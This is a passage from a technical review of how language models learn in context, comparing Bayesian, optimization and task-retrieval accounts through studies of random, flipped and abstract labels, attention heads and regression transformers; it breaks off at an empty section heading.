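In Lin and Lee's full model, each group also has its own typical inputs, so the inputs alone are evidence about the task. They use this to explain early ascent, in which error rises with the first few demonstrations and later falls. GPT-3 had already shown this effect on LAMBADA, where its accuracy was 76.2 percent without demonstrations, 72.5 percent with one and 86.4 percent with more. Xie and colleagues had attributed it to the unnatural structure of the prompt, whereas Lin and Lee suggest that a few demonstrations can lead the model to retrieve the wrong skill.

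In Lin and Lee's simplest simulation, two groups follow different rules, one with inputs around 1 and the other with inputs around −1. The prompt combines the first group's inputs with the second group's rule. The model treats outputs as noisier than inputs, so the inputs have more influence at first and the first group gains weight. The error rises while this retrieval dominates, up to about 32 demonstrations. With longer prompts, the estimate shifts to the right rule and the error falls. Lin and Lee prove that this initial rise in error, called early ascent, must occur if the groups are narrow enough and the misleading task predicts worse than no demonstrations. They also observed it in transformers trained on nonlinear regression and on sequences of discrete tokens.

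In one illustrative case, a prompt to GPT-3.5 paired an English question about the color of apples with its Korean translation, then asked in English about the color of bananas. GPT-3.5 replied in Korean that bananas are yellow instead of translating the question. This is a plausible example of retrieving the wrong skill, but it doesn't show that GPT-3's drop on LAMBADA had the same cause.

Lin and Lee's model also makes a new prediction, which they call bounded efficacy. If the outputs in a prompt are slightly wrong for a common task, the first few demonstrations should help a language model perform that task. With more demonstrations, the language model should learn the wrong outputs and get worse at the common task. Lin and Lee tested this on GPT-4 with additions of two-digit numbers in which a question mark replaced the plus sign and every demonstration gave the sum plus one.

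| Demonstrations | Error rate for ordinary addition | Error rate for the sum plus one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 36.2% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 95.9% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 24.4% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 16.8% |

After two demonstrations, GPT-4 usually gave the ordinary sum, even though both contradicted it, but after eight it usually added one to the sum. The pattern fits the prediction well, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 shifted a stored task. If "add, then add one" were a stored task with a low prior, re-weighting alone could produce the same reversal. Lin and Lee found a similar pattern in several language models, whose error rates began to rise much earlier with random labels than with true ones.

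### The posterior as the answer to a minimization problem

Bayesian inference can be written as optimization even when there are only two stored tasks and nothing to fit. As Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026) recount in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, the econometrician Arnold Zellner treated inference in 1988 as a way of processing information. A rule takes in a prior and a likelihood and produces a new distribution over tasks, q. Zellner's criterion for the best rule amounts to choosing the q that minimizes

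J(q) = expected loss under q + KL divergence of q from the prior

Here the loss of a task is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the demonstrations. The first term favors tasks that fit the demonstrations, and the second penalizes moving away from the prior. The minimum is the posterior. A short proof, which *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) gives, rewrites the objective as

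J(q) = KL divergence of q from the posterior − log p(demonstrations)

The last term does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q is the posterior.

In the earlier example with ordinary and swapped labels, the prior probability of ordinary labels was 0.9, and one swapped demonstration lowered it to 0.69. Keeping the prior would give J = 1.47, with zero divergence but a high expected loss. Putting all the probability on swapped labels would give 2.53, mostly from the divergence. The posterior gives 1.35, the lowest possible value. In the regression example, the part of J that depends on the mean of q is the ridge loss, so the identity includes the earlier equivalence as a special case.

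A procedure can compute a posterior without being an optimizer, because the identity describes only the answer. A calculator that divides 10 by 6 returns the value of w that minimizes the ridge loss without trying any other value. Gradient descent searches for the same minimum, passing through 1, 1.4 and 1.56.

Updating rules other than Bayes' rule can also produce results that minimize some quantity. Strzalecki (2024), in *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating*, multiplies the expected loss in J by a constant and obtains rules that give too much or too little weight to the evidence. With a constant of one half, a swapped demonstration would raise the probability of swapped labels from 0.10 to 0.18, compared with 0.31 under Bayes' rule. One can even describe an arbitrary rule as minimizing the distance from its own output.

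"Best" also has a narrow meaning in Zellner's result. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif point out that the result depends on how Zellner measured information. By his measure, a rule loses information if its output is more concentrated around the truth than the posterior is. With two stored tasks, for example, the minimum of J puts nearly all the probability on w = 1, although the demonstrations follow w = 2.

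When calculating a posterior exactly would take too much computation, some programs search for an approximation instead. They restrict q to a manageable family of distributions and improve it step by step, a method called variational inference. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) notes that Zellner's identity immediately suggests such approximations. A transformer might work this way, but accurate predictions alone would not show that it does.

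### What a system computes and how it computes it

The neuroscientist David Marr separated these questions by describing information-processing systems at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) recommends his scheme to machine-learning researchers. In the regression example, the levels would be as follows.

| Level | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and for what purpose? | The posterior mean of w, to predict the next output |
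| Algorithmic | Which representations and steps does it use? | One division, repeated gradient steps, or an average over a long list of values of w |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Attention heads and feedforward networks |

The inference view mainly concerns the computational level, or what the network computes, while the optimization view mainly concerns the algorithm it uses. The two conflict only if they make different predictions, or if someone takes the inference view to mean that the network explicitly represents a posterior. The retrieval view covers both levels. It holds that a model can do only a limited set of tasks and that the definitions of those tasks are stored in its weights.

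In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues use the same distinction in a debate about human thought. They argue that a system of symbols, such as a grammar, can describe the problem a mind has to solve even if the mind does not solve it by manipulating symbols. Similarly, Bayes' rule could describe the problem a transformer has to solve even if the transformer does not solve it by applying the rule.

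Researchers can also apply Marr's levels to two different systems, the training procedure and the trained model. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), some earlier work treated the training procedure as the algorithm, but recent methods make it possible to study the trained model's algorithm. For in-context learning, the two algorithms are easy to confuse because gradient descent is a candidate for both, but training a model by gradient descent is no evidence that its forward pass uses gradient descent.

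The levels are not completely separate. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points to research on which algorithm makes the best use of limited computation. A three-layer network may be too small to compute an exact solution, and the best it can do might be three well-chosen gradient steps. Its predictions would then differ slightly from the posterior mean, and the pattern of errors would be evidence about the algorithm.

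### Amortized inference

Prior-data fitted networks are an example of amortized inference, which *SelectPFN* (2026) defines as replacing the computation for each dataset with a network trained once on simulated data. According to *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025), such networks predict without iteratively adapting to the new data.

If the two demonstrations always have inputs 1 and 2, the posterior mean of w is (y₁ + 2y₂) / 6. A single layer with fixed weights 1/6 and 1/3 would compute this estimate directly from the outputs. Training would have found those weights by minimizing errors over many simulated problems. The trained layer would give the Bayesian answer for any two outputs without comparing candidates, representing a posterior or storing a list of tasks.

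The layer would fail if the inputs changed. With the demonstrations (1, 2) and (3, 6), the posterior mean is 1.82, but the fixed weights would give 2.33. A more flexible network would learn to take the inputs into account, but only as well as its training data required. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem. The networks generally matched the posterior predictive very well, but some error remained in situations rare under the prior, even in larger models, and independently trained networks disagreed with one another.

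Both a direct map and a short run of gradient descent can break down on unfamiliar inputs, so such errors don't show that a network uses a learned shortcut. An optimizer that ran until it converged could handle rare cases as well as common ones, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can take only so many steps. If its step size were fixed at 0.1, gradient descent on the ridge loss would diverge for the inputs 3 and 4, where the loss curves much more steeply.

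Amortization is compatible with iterative optimization. Most of the computation needed to find a good procedure happens during training, but that procedure may itself be iterative. The regression networks of von Oswald and colleagues learned from many problems how to solve the next one quickly, apparently by taking gradient-like steps.

### Differences that experiments can detect

We can compare the views by changing which output goes with which input. Swapping the two outputs makes the demonstrations (1, 4) and (2, 2). With the standard normal prior, the estimate of w falls from 1.67 to 1.33. With the two stored tasks, it stays at 1 because w = 1 still fits far better than w = −1. A model that ignores the pairing is therefore probably selecting from a limited set of tasks. A model that uses the pairing may still be retrieving a task, since some stored tasks, such as ordinary and swapped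 labels, differ only in which output belongs to which input.

Tasks that were absent from pretraining separate the priors more clearly. After twenty demonstrations of w = 2, the broad prior gives a prediction of 5.88 for an input of 3, while the prior limited to the two stored tasks still gives 3. Success on a new task is evidence against a fixed list of skills but not against Bayesian inference, because the prior might be broad enough to include the new task. With language models, it is hard to find a task that is really new rather than rare or a combination of familiar parts.

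Coherence tests the Bayesian view in particular. If the demonstrations are independent given the task, Bayes' rule fixes how much each should change the prediction, and their order should make no difference. For (1, 4) and (2, 2), the posterior mean is 1.33 in either order. A network that started at w = 0 and took one gradient step of size 0.1 on the squared error of each demonstration in turn would end at 0.64 in the order given and at 0.76 in the reverse order. Incoherent updates would be evidence against exact Bayesian inference, but they would not rule out retrieval or optimization. Any algorithm that computes the right posterior predictive would produce coherent updates.

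Those three tests examine what a model computes, so none of them can show that it searches. To show search, researchers have to look for iterative refinement inside the network, as in the three-layer example with the edited estimate. Finding intermediate results is not enough, because a network could produce them without searching. For example, it could add up the products of inputs and outputs to get 10, add the penalty to the squared inputs to get 6, and then divide. Researchers probing successive layers would find useful intermediate results, much as Akyürek and colleagues did, but no layer would hold a provisional value of w for the next layer to improve.

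## Recognizing a task versus learning one

If a model uses demonstrations only to identify a task it already knows, wrong labels should hardly matter. A few movie reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" show that the task is sentiment classification, even when some of the labels are wrong. A model that fits a rule to the demonstrations should instead learn a wrong rule from wrong labels. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by giving language models prompts with random labels.

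### Random labels in the prompt

"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" (Min et al., 2022) tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-J and GPT-3, on 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. The paper tested each model with both a direct and a channel method. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the input, while the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable.

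Random labels in the demonstrations lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J kept 97 percent of its gain from demonstrations in multiple choice, although its performance in classification fell by nearly 10 percent. Using more than eight demonstrations helped little, whether the labels were correct or random. This is easier to explain if the model is identifying a task than if it is fitting a rule, because a fitted rule should keep improving with more data.

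Other parts of the prompt mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with random sentences from a news corpus, performance fell by a further 3 to 16 points in three of the four combinations of model and method they tried. Using random English words as labels lowered performance by 5 to 16 points with the direct method but by at most 2 with the channel method, which doesn't generate labels. Prompts that listed only inputs or only labels performed about as badly as prompts with no demonstrations, or worse.

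Random labels affected MetaICL the least, lowering its score by at most 0.9 points. MetaICL is a version of GPT-2 that researchers trained further on many tasks in few-shot format. This training for in-context learning seems to have taught the model to rely on easier cues, such as the format, rather than on the labels.

The results of Min and colleagues suggest that language models do not learn new tasks in context, if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels from the prompt. The models do learn if the term also covers adapting to the kind of input, the possible labels and the format. The pretrained model must already associate good reviews with the word "positive", which Min and colleagues noted agrees with Reynolds and McDonell's idea of task location. Min and colleagues added that in-context learning might fail on tasks whose input-label relation the model had not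 learned in pretraining.

### How general the result was

The averages hid large differences between datasets. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX on 17 classification datasets and fitted a line relating accuracy to the share of correct labels. With the direct method, accuracy fell by up to 0.309 percentage points on average for each percentage-point drop in the share of correct labels. Random labels in a two-class task are wrong about half the time, so this slope implies a loss of about 15 points, far more than the 2.6 that Min and colleagues had reported.

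On a hate-speech dataset, the slope was 0.815, and GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels. Class imbalance may explain some of this. One class is much more common in that dataset, so wrong labels also change how often each label appears in the prompt, and models tend to favor frequent labels. But when Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels in prompts for imbalanced datasets, the average slope was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J.

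For other datasets the slope was close to zero, mostly because the models could hardly do the task at all. A model that scores 52 percent on a two-way task with correct labels can lose only about two points before it is guessing. Yoo and colleagues therefore also related the damage from random labels to the total benefit of demonstrations:

effect ratio = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy without demonstrations)

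With accuracies of 75, 70 and 60 percent, for example, the ratio is 5/15, so a third of the benefit depends on correct labels. This ratio also varied widely between datasets.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Models were less sensitive to labels when they used the channel method, as in many of Min and colleagues' main results, or when prompts described the task in more detail. The effect of more detailed prompts makes sense if labels help to identify the task, because the description already does some of that. Min and colleagues had themselves found a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on one financial dataset, and wrote that individual datasets might behave differently from the average.

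### What Bayes' rule says about random labels

Random labels are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the inference view. Suppose the ordinary sentiment task gives the usual label a probability of 0.99, and 8 of 16 demonstrations have the wrong label. The probability of the 16 labels is then about 10⁻¹⁶ under the ordinary task, but 0.5¹⁶, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, under a rival task in which labels are independent of the inputs. The evidence favors the rival by more than 100 billion to one, so a Bayesian predictor should abandon the ordinary task unless its prior probability for the rival was extremely low.

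The Stanford AI Lab post replies that random labels remove only one of several sources of evidence. The inputs, the set of labels and the format still indicate sentiment classification, so the model can infer the task if this evidence outweighs the noise from the random pairing. But a wrong label does more harm than a missing one, because it is evidence against the ordinary task. The reply is most convincing if pretraining text contained many mislabeled examples, so that the model assigns errors a higher probability, or if it almost never contained random labels, so that the random-label hypothesis starts with a tiny prior.

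Suppose the usual label has a probability of only 0.8, as in the earlier example with business news, and the rival has a prior of 0.1. After 16 demonstrations, half of them wrong, the rival's posterior is 0.80. The predicted probability of the correct label falls from 0.77 to 0.56. This is still above one half, so the predictor's top answer and accuracy do not change.

Small losses in accuracy are therefore compatible with Bayesian inference, but the model's confidence should drop considerably. Min and colleagues measured only whether the answers were right, so their results don't show whether confidence dropped.

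### Separating recognition from learning

Accuracy with ordinary labels combines two abilities, and Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to measure them separately. They define task recognition as the case in which

p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

where x is the query, y is a possible output, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the inputs and labels of the demonstrations. On the left, the prediction may depend on which label belongs to which input. On the right, it depends only on the collection of inputs and the collection of labels. A model that satisfies the equation gives the same answer if two demonstrations exchange their labels. Task learning, in contrast, means acquiring from the pairs a mapping that the model did not see in pretraining.

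Pan and colleagues compared three conditions.

| Condition | Labels in the demonstrations | Ability it is meant to measure |
|---|---|---|
| GOLD | Correct labels in ordinary words | Recognition and learning together |
| RANDOM | Ordinary words assigned at random | Recognition |
| ABSTRACT | Numbers, letters or symbols, assigned consistently within a prompt | Learning |

Even abstract labels can carry meaning. The models tended to associate "0" with negative sentiment, for instance, so Pan and colleagues randomly reassigned the symbols to classes for every prompt. They also removed any wording that described the task.

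The 16 datasets covered sentiment, toxicity, topic, stance, and whether one sentence follows from or paraphrases another. The models were GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters) and two families from Meta, LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion). Accuracy in the RANDOM condition hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. With only eight demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model was about 10 points more accurate than guessing, and the smallest OPT model about 5.

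In small models, ABSTRACT accuracy was mostly below RANDOM accuracy, and extra demonstrations did not help much. In large models, ABSTRACT accuracy rose steeply with the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary symbols as with ordinary correct labels. LLaMA with 65 billion parameters improved in the same way but still did slightly worse with symbols than with correct labels. These results explain much of the earlier disagreement, since most of the models Min and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters or fewer.

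A larger model may recognize tasks better but also pay more attention to wrong labels, and these two effects could cancel out, producing the flat RANDOM results. RANDOM isolates recognition only if the model ignores how inputs are paired with labels, but the ABSTRACT results show that large models can use this pairing.

ABSTRACT has the opposite problem, because a model that already understands sentiment does not have to learn what makes a review positive. It only has to work out whether "0" means positive or negative, and a few demonstrations can settle that choice between two mappings. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models may run implicit gradient descent or map the patterns in the prompt to concepts from pretraining, and that such mechanisms could to some extent count as "an advanced form of 'task recognition'".

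The Stanford post describes how this might work in a Bayesian model. A concept could combine several latent variables, such as one for the meaning of the text and another for an operation like permuting labels. The model could then infer a combination it had never seen. The post cites a test in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports. Pan and colleagues found that ABSTRACT accuracy rose faster for sentiment than for inference between sentences, where the model has to do more than attach new names to familiar categories. This result fits the idea that success depends partly on skills the model already has.

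### Labels that contradict pretraining

Arbitrary labels only require a model to learn new names, whereas flipped labels require it to act against associations it already has. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested both kinds of label on GPT-3, InstructGPT, Codex and two versions of Google's PaLM. In the flipped condition, good reviews were labeled "negative" and bad ones "positive". The researchers scored the queries by their ordinary labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would score 0 percent.

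When all the labels were flipped, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent. PaLM's fell as low as 31 percent. Smaller models mostly kept giving the ordinary answers, and the largest GPT-3 model fell only to chance. With the unrelated labels "foo" and "bar", small models also lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM with 8 or 62 billion parameters did no better than chance, but the 540-billion-parameter version did clearly better. The PaLM results are the best evidence that size is responsible, because the three versions had the same training data, while OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of some of its models.

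Instruction tuning, which is additional training on tasks phrased as instructions, had a mixed effect. It raised the smallest PaLM model's accuracy with unrelated labels by 9.6 points, but no instruction-tuned PaLM model scored below chance with flipped labels. Wei and colleagues concluded that the tuning strengthened both the ability to learn mappings and the reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings, and that it strengthened this reliance more. Such tuning does not always prevent a model from following flipped labels. The InstructGPT models followed them, although OpenAI had also trained those models to follow instructions.

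*Beyond the Black Box* proposes a Bayesian explanation of such results. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) uses a Dirichlet distribution, a prior that works like a set of imaginary earlier observations. Suppose pretraining is worth 18 observations of "positive" after good reviews and 2 of "negative". After n good reviews with flipped labels, the predicted probability of "negative" is

(2 + n) / (20 + n)

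The probability of a flipped label reaches 0.5 after 16 consistent demonstrations and 0.92 after 200. An unrelated label such as "foo" might start with one imaginary observation for each class, and 16 consistent demonstrations would raise its probability to 0.94. The model therefore learns flipped labels more slowly than unrelated ones, but it learns them almost perfectly if the prompt is long enough.

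### Whether demonstrations can overcome pretraining

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested how random labels affect confidence and what eventually happens when labels are flipped. They measured accuracy and the log-likelihood of the correct label for every number of demonstrations that fitted into the prompt, using models from the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families. The table shows how much random labels lowered the log-likelihood at the longest prompt length.

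| Dataset | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| AG News (topic) | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Hate Speech | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| MQP (do two medical questions mean the same?) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

In natural logarithms, a loss of 0.51 means the probability of the correct label was typically about 40 percent lower. The small values for RTE and MQP are weak evidence, because the smaller models struggled with those tasks even with correct labels. Accuracy sometimes barely changed while confidence fell, as in the Bayesian example. The Falcon models' predictions on SST-2 also became more uncertain as the number of random labels grew.

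Kossen and colleagues give several reasons why Min and colleagues found that random labels had little effect. Min and colleagues measured accuracy, which is less sensitive than probabilities, and used only 16 demonstrations. Only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters, and some of their scores may have been close to guessing. Kossen and colleagues also dispute Pan and colleagues' finding that random labels make no significant difference to small models, because random labels often did change these models' probabilities.

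The models learned to predict flipped labels better than chance, but remained less certain than with ordinary labels. In LLaMA-2 70B, the entropy was higher by 0.17 on SST-2 and by 1.00 on AG News. The curves had leveled off by the end of the prompt, so Kossen and colleagues think more demonstrations would probably not have closed the gap. Telling the models in the prompt that the labels were flipped helped at first but not in the end. Arbitrary labels, such as A for negative and B for positive, were easier to learn than flipped ones and harder than ordinary ones. It made no difference which letter stood for which class.

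The simple Dirichlet model predicts this order of difficulty. It does not predict the plateau, because its imaginary observations matter less as real ones accumulate. Kossen and colleagues also flipped the labels partway through a prompt. After equal numbers of ordinary and flipped demonstrations, the models favored whichever kind had come last.

Kossen and colleagues say that their results do not support Wei and colleagues' claim that large models can override what they learned in pretraining, but the two findings are closer than this suggests. Wei and colleagues tested whether flipped labels changed the model's top answer, which they often did. Kossen and colleagues asked whether a model could become as confident in the flipped labels as in ordinary ones, and it did not. Even text-davinci-002 followed the flipped labels in at most 77.5 percent of cases, while its accuracy on ordinary labels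 was 90.3 percent.

The plateau may depend on the models. Kossen and colleagues did not test any trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the open models of 2023 limited the length of their prompts. Current models are far more capable and accept much longer prompts. In Lin and Lee's addition test, GPT-4 already usually gave the altered sum after eight demonstrations, although the test measured accuracy, not confidence.

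### Private messages and memorized benchmarks

A model may have seen any of these datasets, or similar tasks, in pretraining. Kossen and colleagues therefore made a new task from private messages between two of them, in which the model had to say who had written each message. LLaMA-2 did better than chance at every size, and its accuracy improved with both the number of demonstrations and model size. Among the other models, only one instruction-tuned Falcon model failed to beat chance.

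A model may have a general ability to tell writers apart, but it could not have had prior information about these two people's styles or which name went with which style. A model that satisfied Pan and colleagues' equation could not have connected a style with a name. This result is therefore stronger evidence of learning than success with arbitrary sentiment labels. Still, the two writers might have differed in a familiar feature, such as punctuation or sentence length. The model would then have had to learn only which feature mattered and which writer it indicated.

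Memorization also affects how we should read the random-label results. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found that both few-shot and many-shot prompts usually brought out more memorized training data than prompts without demonstrations. Inputs shown without their labels were the most effective at this. Few-shot prompts improved performance when they brought out a high level of memorization, about 40 percent, and performance correlated strongly with memorization wherever demonstrations helped.

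If a model has memorized part of a benchmark, the inputs in the prompt could help it recall the answers, and the labels in the prompt would then matter less. A correlation between how often a dataset appears in pretraining and how well the model performs on it cannot establish that memorization caused the improvement, because frequent datasets may be easier for other reasons. Still, the private messages have another advantage as a test, because the model had no memorized answers to recall.

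### Attention heads for recognition and learning

If recognition and learning are separate processes, different parts of the network might carry them out. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads that specialize in one or the other. They tested six Llama 3, Qwen and Yi models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, on seven classification datasets with eight demonstrations per prompt.

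The vector that an attention head adds at the last token directly raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. A head's recognition score is the length of the part of this vector that lies in the space spanned by the label tokens' output vectors. Its learning score is the average amount by which the vector raises the correct label's score relative to the other labels' scores, divided by the recognition score.

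Suppose the labels are "positive" and "negative", their vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and the right answer is "positive". A head that raises both labels by 3 has a recognition score of √18, or 4.2, and a learning score of 0. It makes the model answer with one of the two labels without favoring either. A head that raises "positive" by 1 and lowers "negative" by 1 has a recognition score of √2, or 1.4, and a learning score of 2/√2, also 1.4.

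Yang and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring 3 percent of heads of each kind. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that used one of the prompt's labels fell from nearly 100 to about 20 percent, and accuracy collapsed too. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10 percent, while accuracy fell by about 30 percent. The model still usually answered with one of the labels, but chose the wrong one more often.

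Two changes to the prompts supported this division. Scrambling the letters in the demonstrations' inputs made it impossible to learn a mapping from them, and removing the learning heads then made little difference. When the researchers chose the heads on ordinary prompts and then replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens, removing the recognition heads had little effect, while removing the learning heads did about as much damage as before. This suggests that the recognition heads are specific to particular label words, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that recognition heads overlapped more between datasets than learning heads did.

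Recognition heads also overlapped strongly with induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what followed them. In a few-shot prompt that ends with an arrow, such a head attends to the labels after the earlier arrows and copies them. Because every arrow is the same token, matching them does not show which label suits the query, so the head tends to raise the probability of every label in the prompt. Removing the induction heads had much the same effect as removing the recognition heads.

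Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which they defined as the heads whose removal most reduces the score of the correct label. Yang and colleagues report that Yin and Steinhardt found strong overlap between the two kinds, with function-vector heads slightly deeper in the network. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that recognition is important. However, a drop in the correct label's score is ambiguous on its own, because the removed head may have favored that label or raised the scores of all the labels together.

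In the steering experiments, Yang and colleagues added the heads' outputs instead of removing them. They summed the outputs from few-shot prompts and inserted the result into prompts without demonstrations, much as in the task-vector experiments. In classification, the recognition heads' outputs restored accuracy to the few-shot level, and the learning heads' outputs helped less. When the task was to write a positive or negative movie review, the learning heads' outputs worked better, according to ratings by another language model. That task has no short list of permitted answers, so raising the scores of a few labels helps little.

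Yang and colleagues use "recognition" in a narrower sense than Pan and colleagues. To score well in the RANDOM condition, a model has to pick the correct label for each query using what it learned in pretraining. Pan and colleagues count this as recognition, but Yang and colleagues would attribute it to learning heads, which favor the correct label whether the model learned the mapping from the prompt or in pretraining. The learning heads also attended mostly to the query, whereas recognition heads attended more to the demonstrations' labels. With ordinary labels, a "learning head" may be applying a stored skill. These heads' importance for arbitrary labels is better evidence that they help apply a mapping from the prompt, but it does not show where or how the model derived that mapping.

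### Different ways of using the labels

A model that learns arbitrary labels or tells two private writers apart cannot be relying on recognition alone, at least in Pan and colleagues' sense. However, several algorithms could use the labels. Imagine six movie reviews with tones from −3 (very bad) to 3 (very good):

| Tone | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | foo | bar | foo | bar | bar | bar |

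The review with a tone of −2 has the wrong label, and the query has a tone of −2.1. A model that copies the label of the most similar demonstration outputs "bar". A least-squares fit, with −1 for "foo" and 1 for "bar", gives the line 0.33 + 0.29 × tone. It predicts about −0.3 for the query, so the output is "foo". A Bayesian predictor that only chooses between "foo means bad" and "foo means good" also outputs "foo", because five of the six labels support the first mapping.

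Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, ran an extreme version of this test on eight models with up to 40 billion parameters. They placed the query itself, with a wrong label, among six demonstrations. On tasks the models recognized, such as naming capitals, accuracy was lower than with dissimilar demonstrations, but the models did not always copy the wrong label. Smaller models copied it more often, while larger ones relied more on knowledge from pretraining.

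To judge whether a model recognized a task, Zhao and colleagues converted its activations at the labels into words and checked whether a word for the task, such as "capital", ranked high. By this measure, the models did not recognize the task on two datasets, which covered question types and emotions. Instead, they copied the labels of demonstrations similar to the query, and larger models did so more. When no demonstration was similar, the models tended to repeat the first label in the prompt. This copying depends on the labels, so it violates Pan and colleagues' equation, but it involves neither a posterior over tasks nor a loss that the model reduces step by step.

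Even an experiment that ruled out copying would not show whether the model fits a line or chooses between two mappings, because both give the same answer here. Their answers would differ if the boundary between the labels were somewhere unfamiliar, for example if only reviews with a tone above 2 were labeled "bar". A model that could only rename "good" and "bad" would keep misclassifying mildly positive reviews however many demonstrations it saw, while a model that could also fit the boundary's position would learn to classify them correctly.

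## Tasks that pretraining did not contain

A network that can only choose among its training tasks must fail on any other task, as the predictor with two stored tasks and the GINC transformers did. Fitting a rule to the demonstrations can succeed even if the rule was absent from training. Unseen tasks therefore distinguish retrieval from rule-fitting more clearly than changed labels do, as long as researchers know exactly which tasks the training data contained.

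### Regression with a fixed list of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, made such a list by drawing M sets of eight weights from a normal distribution before training. Each set defined one linear rule, and the largest M was about a million. Every training sequence used one of these M rules and had up to 16 demonstrations, with new inputs and noise each time. They then tested the networks on the training rules and on new rules from the same normal distribution.

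They compared each network with two reference predictors, the same ones that Wurgaft and colleagues later used for regression. The memorizing predictor averages the stored weights,

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the total squared error of rule i on the demonstrations so far and σ² is the noise variance, 0.25 here. If one rule's total error is larger than another's by 1, its share of the average is about seven times smaller. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression. The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible error on the training rules, so training directly rewards a network for imitating it. On new rules, ridge regression has the lowest possible error.

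The main network had eight layers and was trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 training rules, it behaved like the memorizing predictor, close to perfect on the training rules and poor on new ones. With more rules, it did much better than the memorizing predictor on new ones and approached ridge regression, but it did worse on the training rules than it could have. Raventós and colleagues also tested rules halfway between two training rules. On these, the network matched the memorizing predictor after training on 32 rules, fell between the two predictors after training on 1,024, and did as well as ridge regression after training on 32,768.

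The threshold they report is the number of rules at which the effect of further training changes. It lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ rules (16,384 and 32,768). Below it, training on more sequences for the same rules made the network specialize in those rules, as expected. Above it, more sequences made the network more like ridge regression, even though imitating the memorizing predictor would have lowered its training loss. A smaller network with four layers had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 rules.

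Adding layers to the small network or widening its activation vectors raised its threshold. Widening the main network made no difference. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse. These results fit the idea that a network with more capacity can store more rules before it needs another method, and that beyond some size extra capacity no longer matters.

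Two further results suggest that the network didn't succeed on new rules simply because the training list had become long enough to cover every possible rule. When the number of inputs rose from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold only doubled each time, from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁶, whereas the number of rules needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Raventós and colleagues also built a blurred memorizing predictor, with a bell curve around each stored rule in place of a single point. Even with the curve width that worked best on new rules, this predictor did worse than the network at intermediate values of M, so the network was not just remembering its training rules imprecisely.

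### What "non-Bayesian" means in this result

Raventós and colleagues call the networks above the threshold non-Bayesian because the networks' predictions differ from those of the best predictor for their training tasks. But a Bayesian learner with a broader prior, the normal distribution over all weights, would make the same predictions as ridge regression. The experiment therefore rules out a prior limited to the training tasks and leaves other priors open. It also rules out the version of the retrieval view in which the network selects a single stored rule.

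The broader prior does not seem to be built into the transformer. When Raventós and colleagues drew the training weights from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution, networks trained on enough rules matched the best predictor for that distribution instead. The networks had apparently learned the type of distribution from a finite sample of rules. This counts against the view that transformers come with one fixed fitting algorithm, such as ridge regression.

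### New kinds of function

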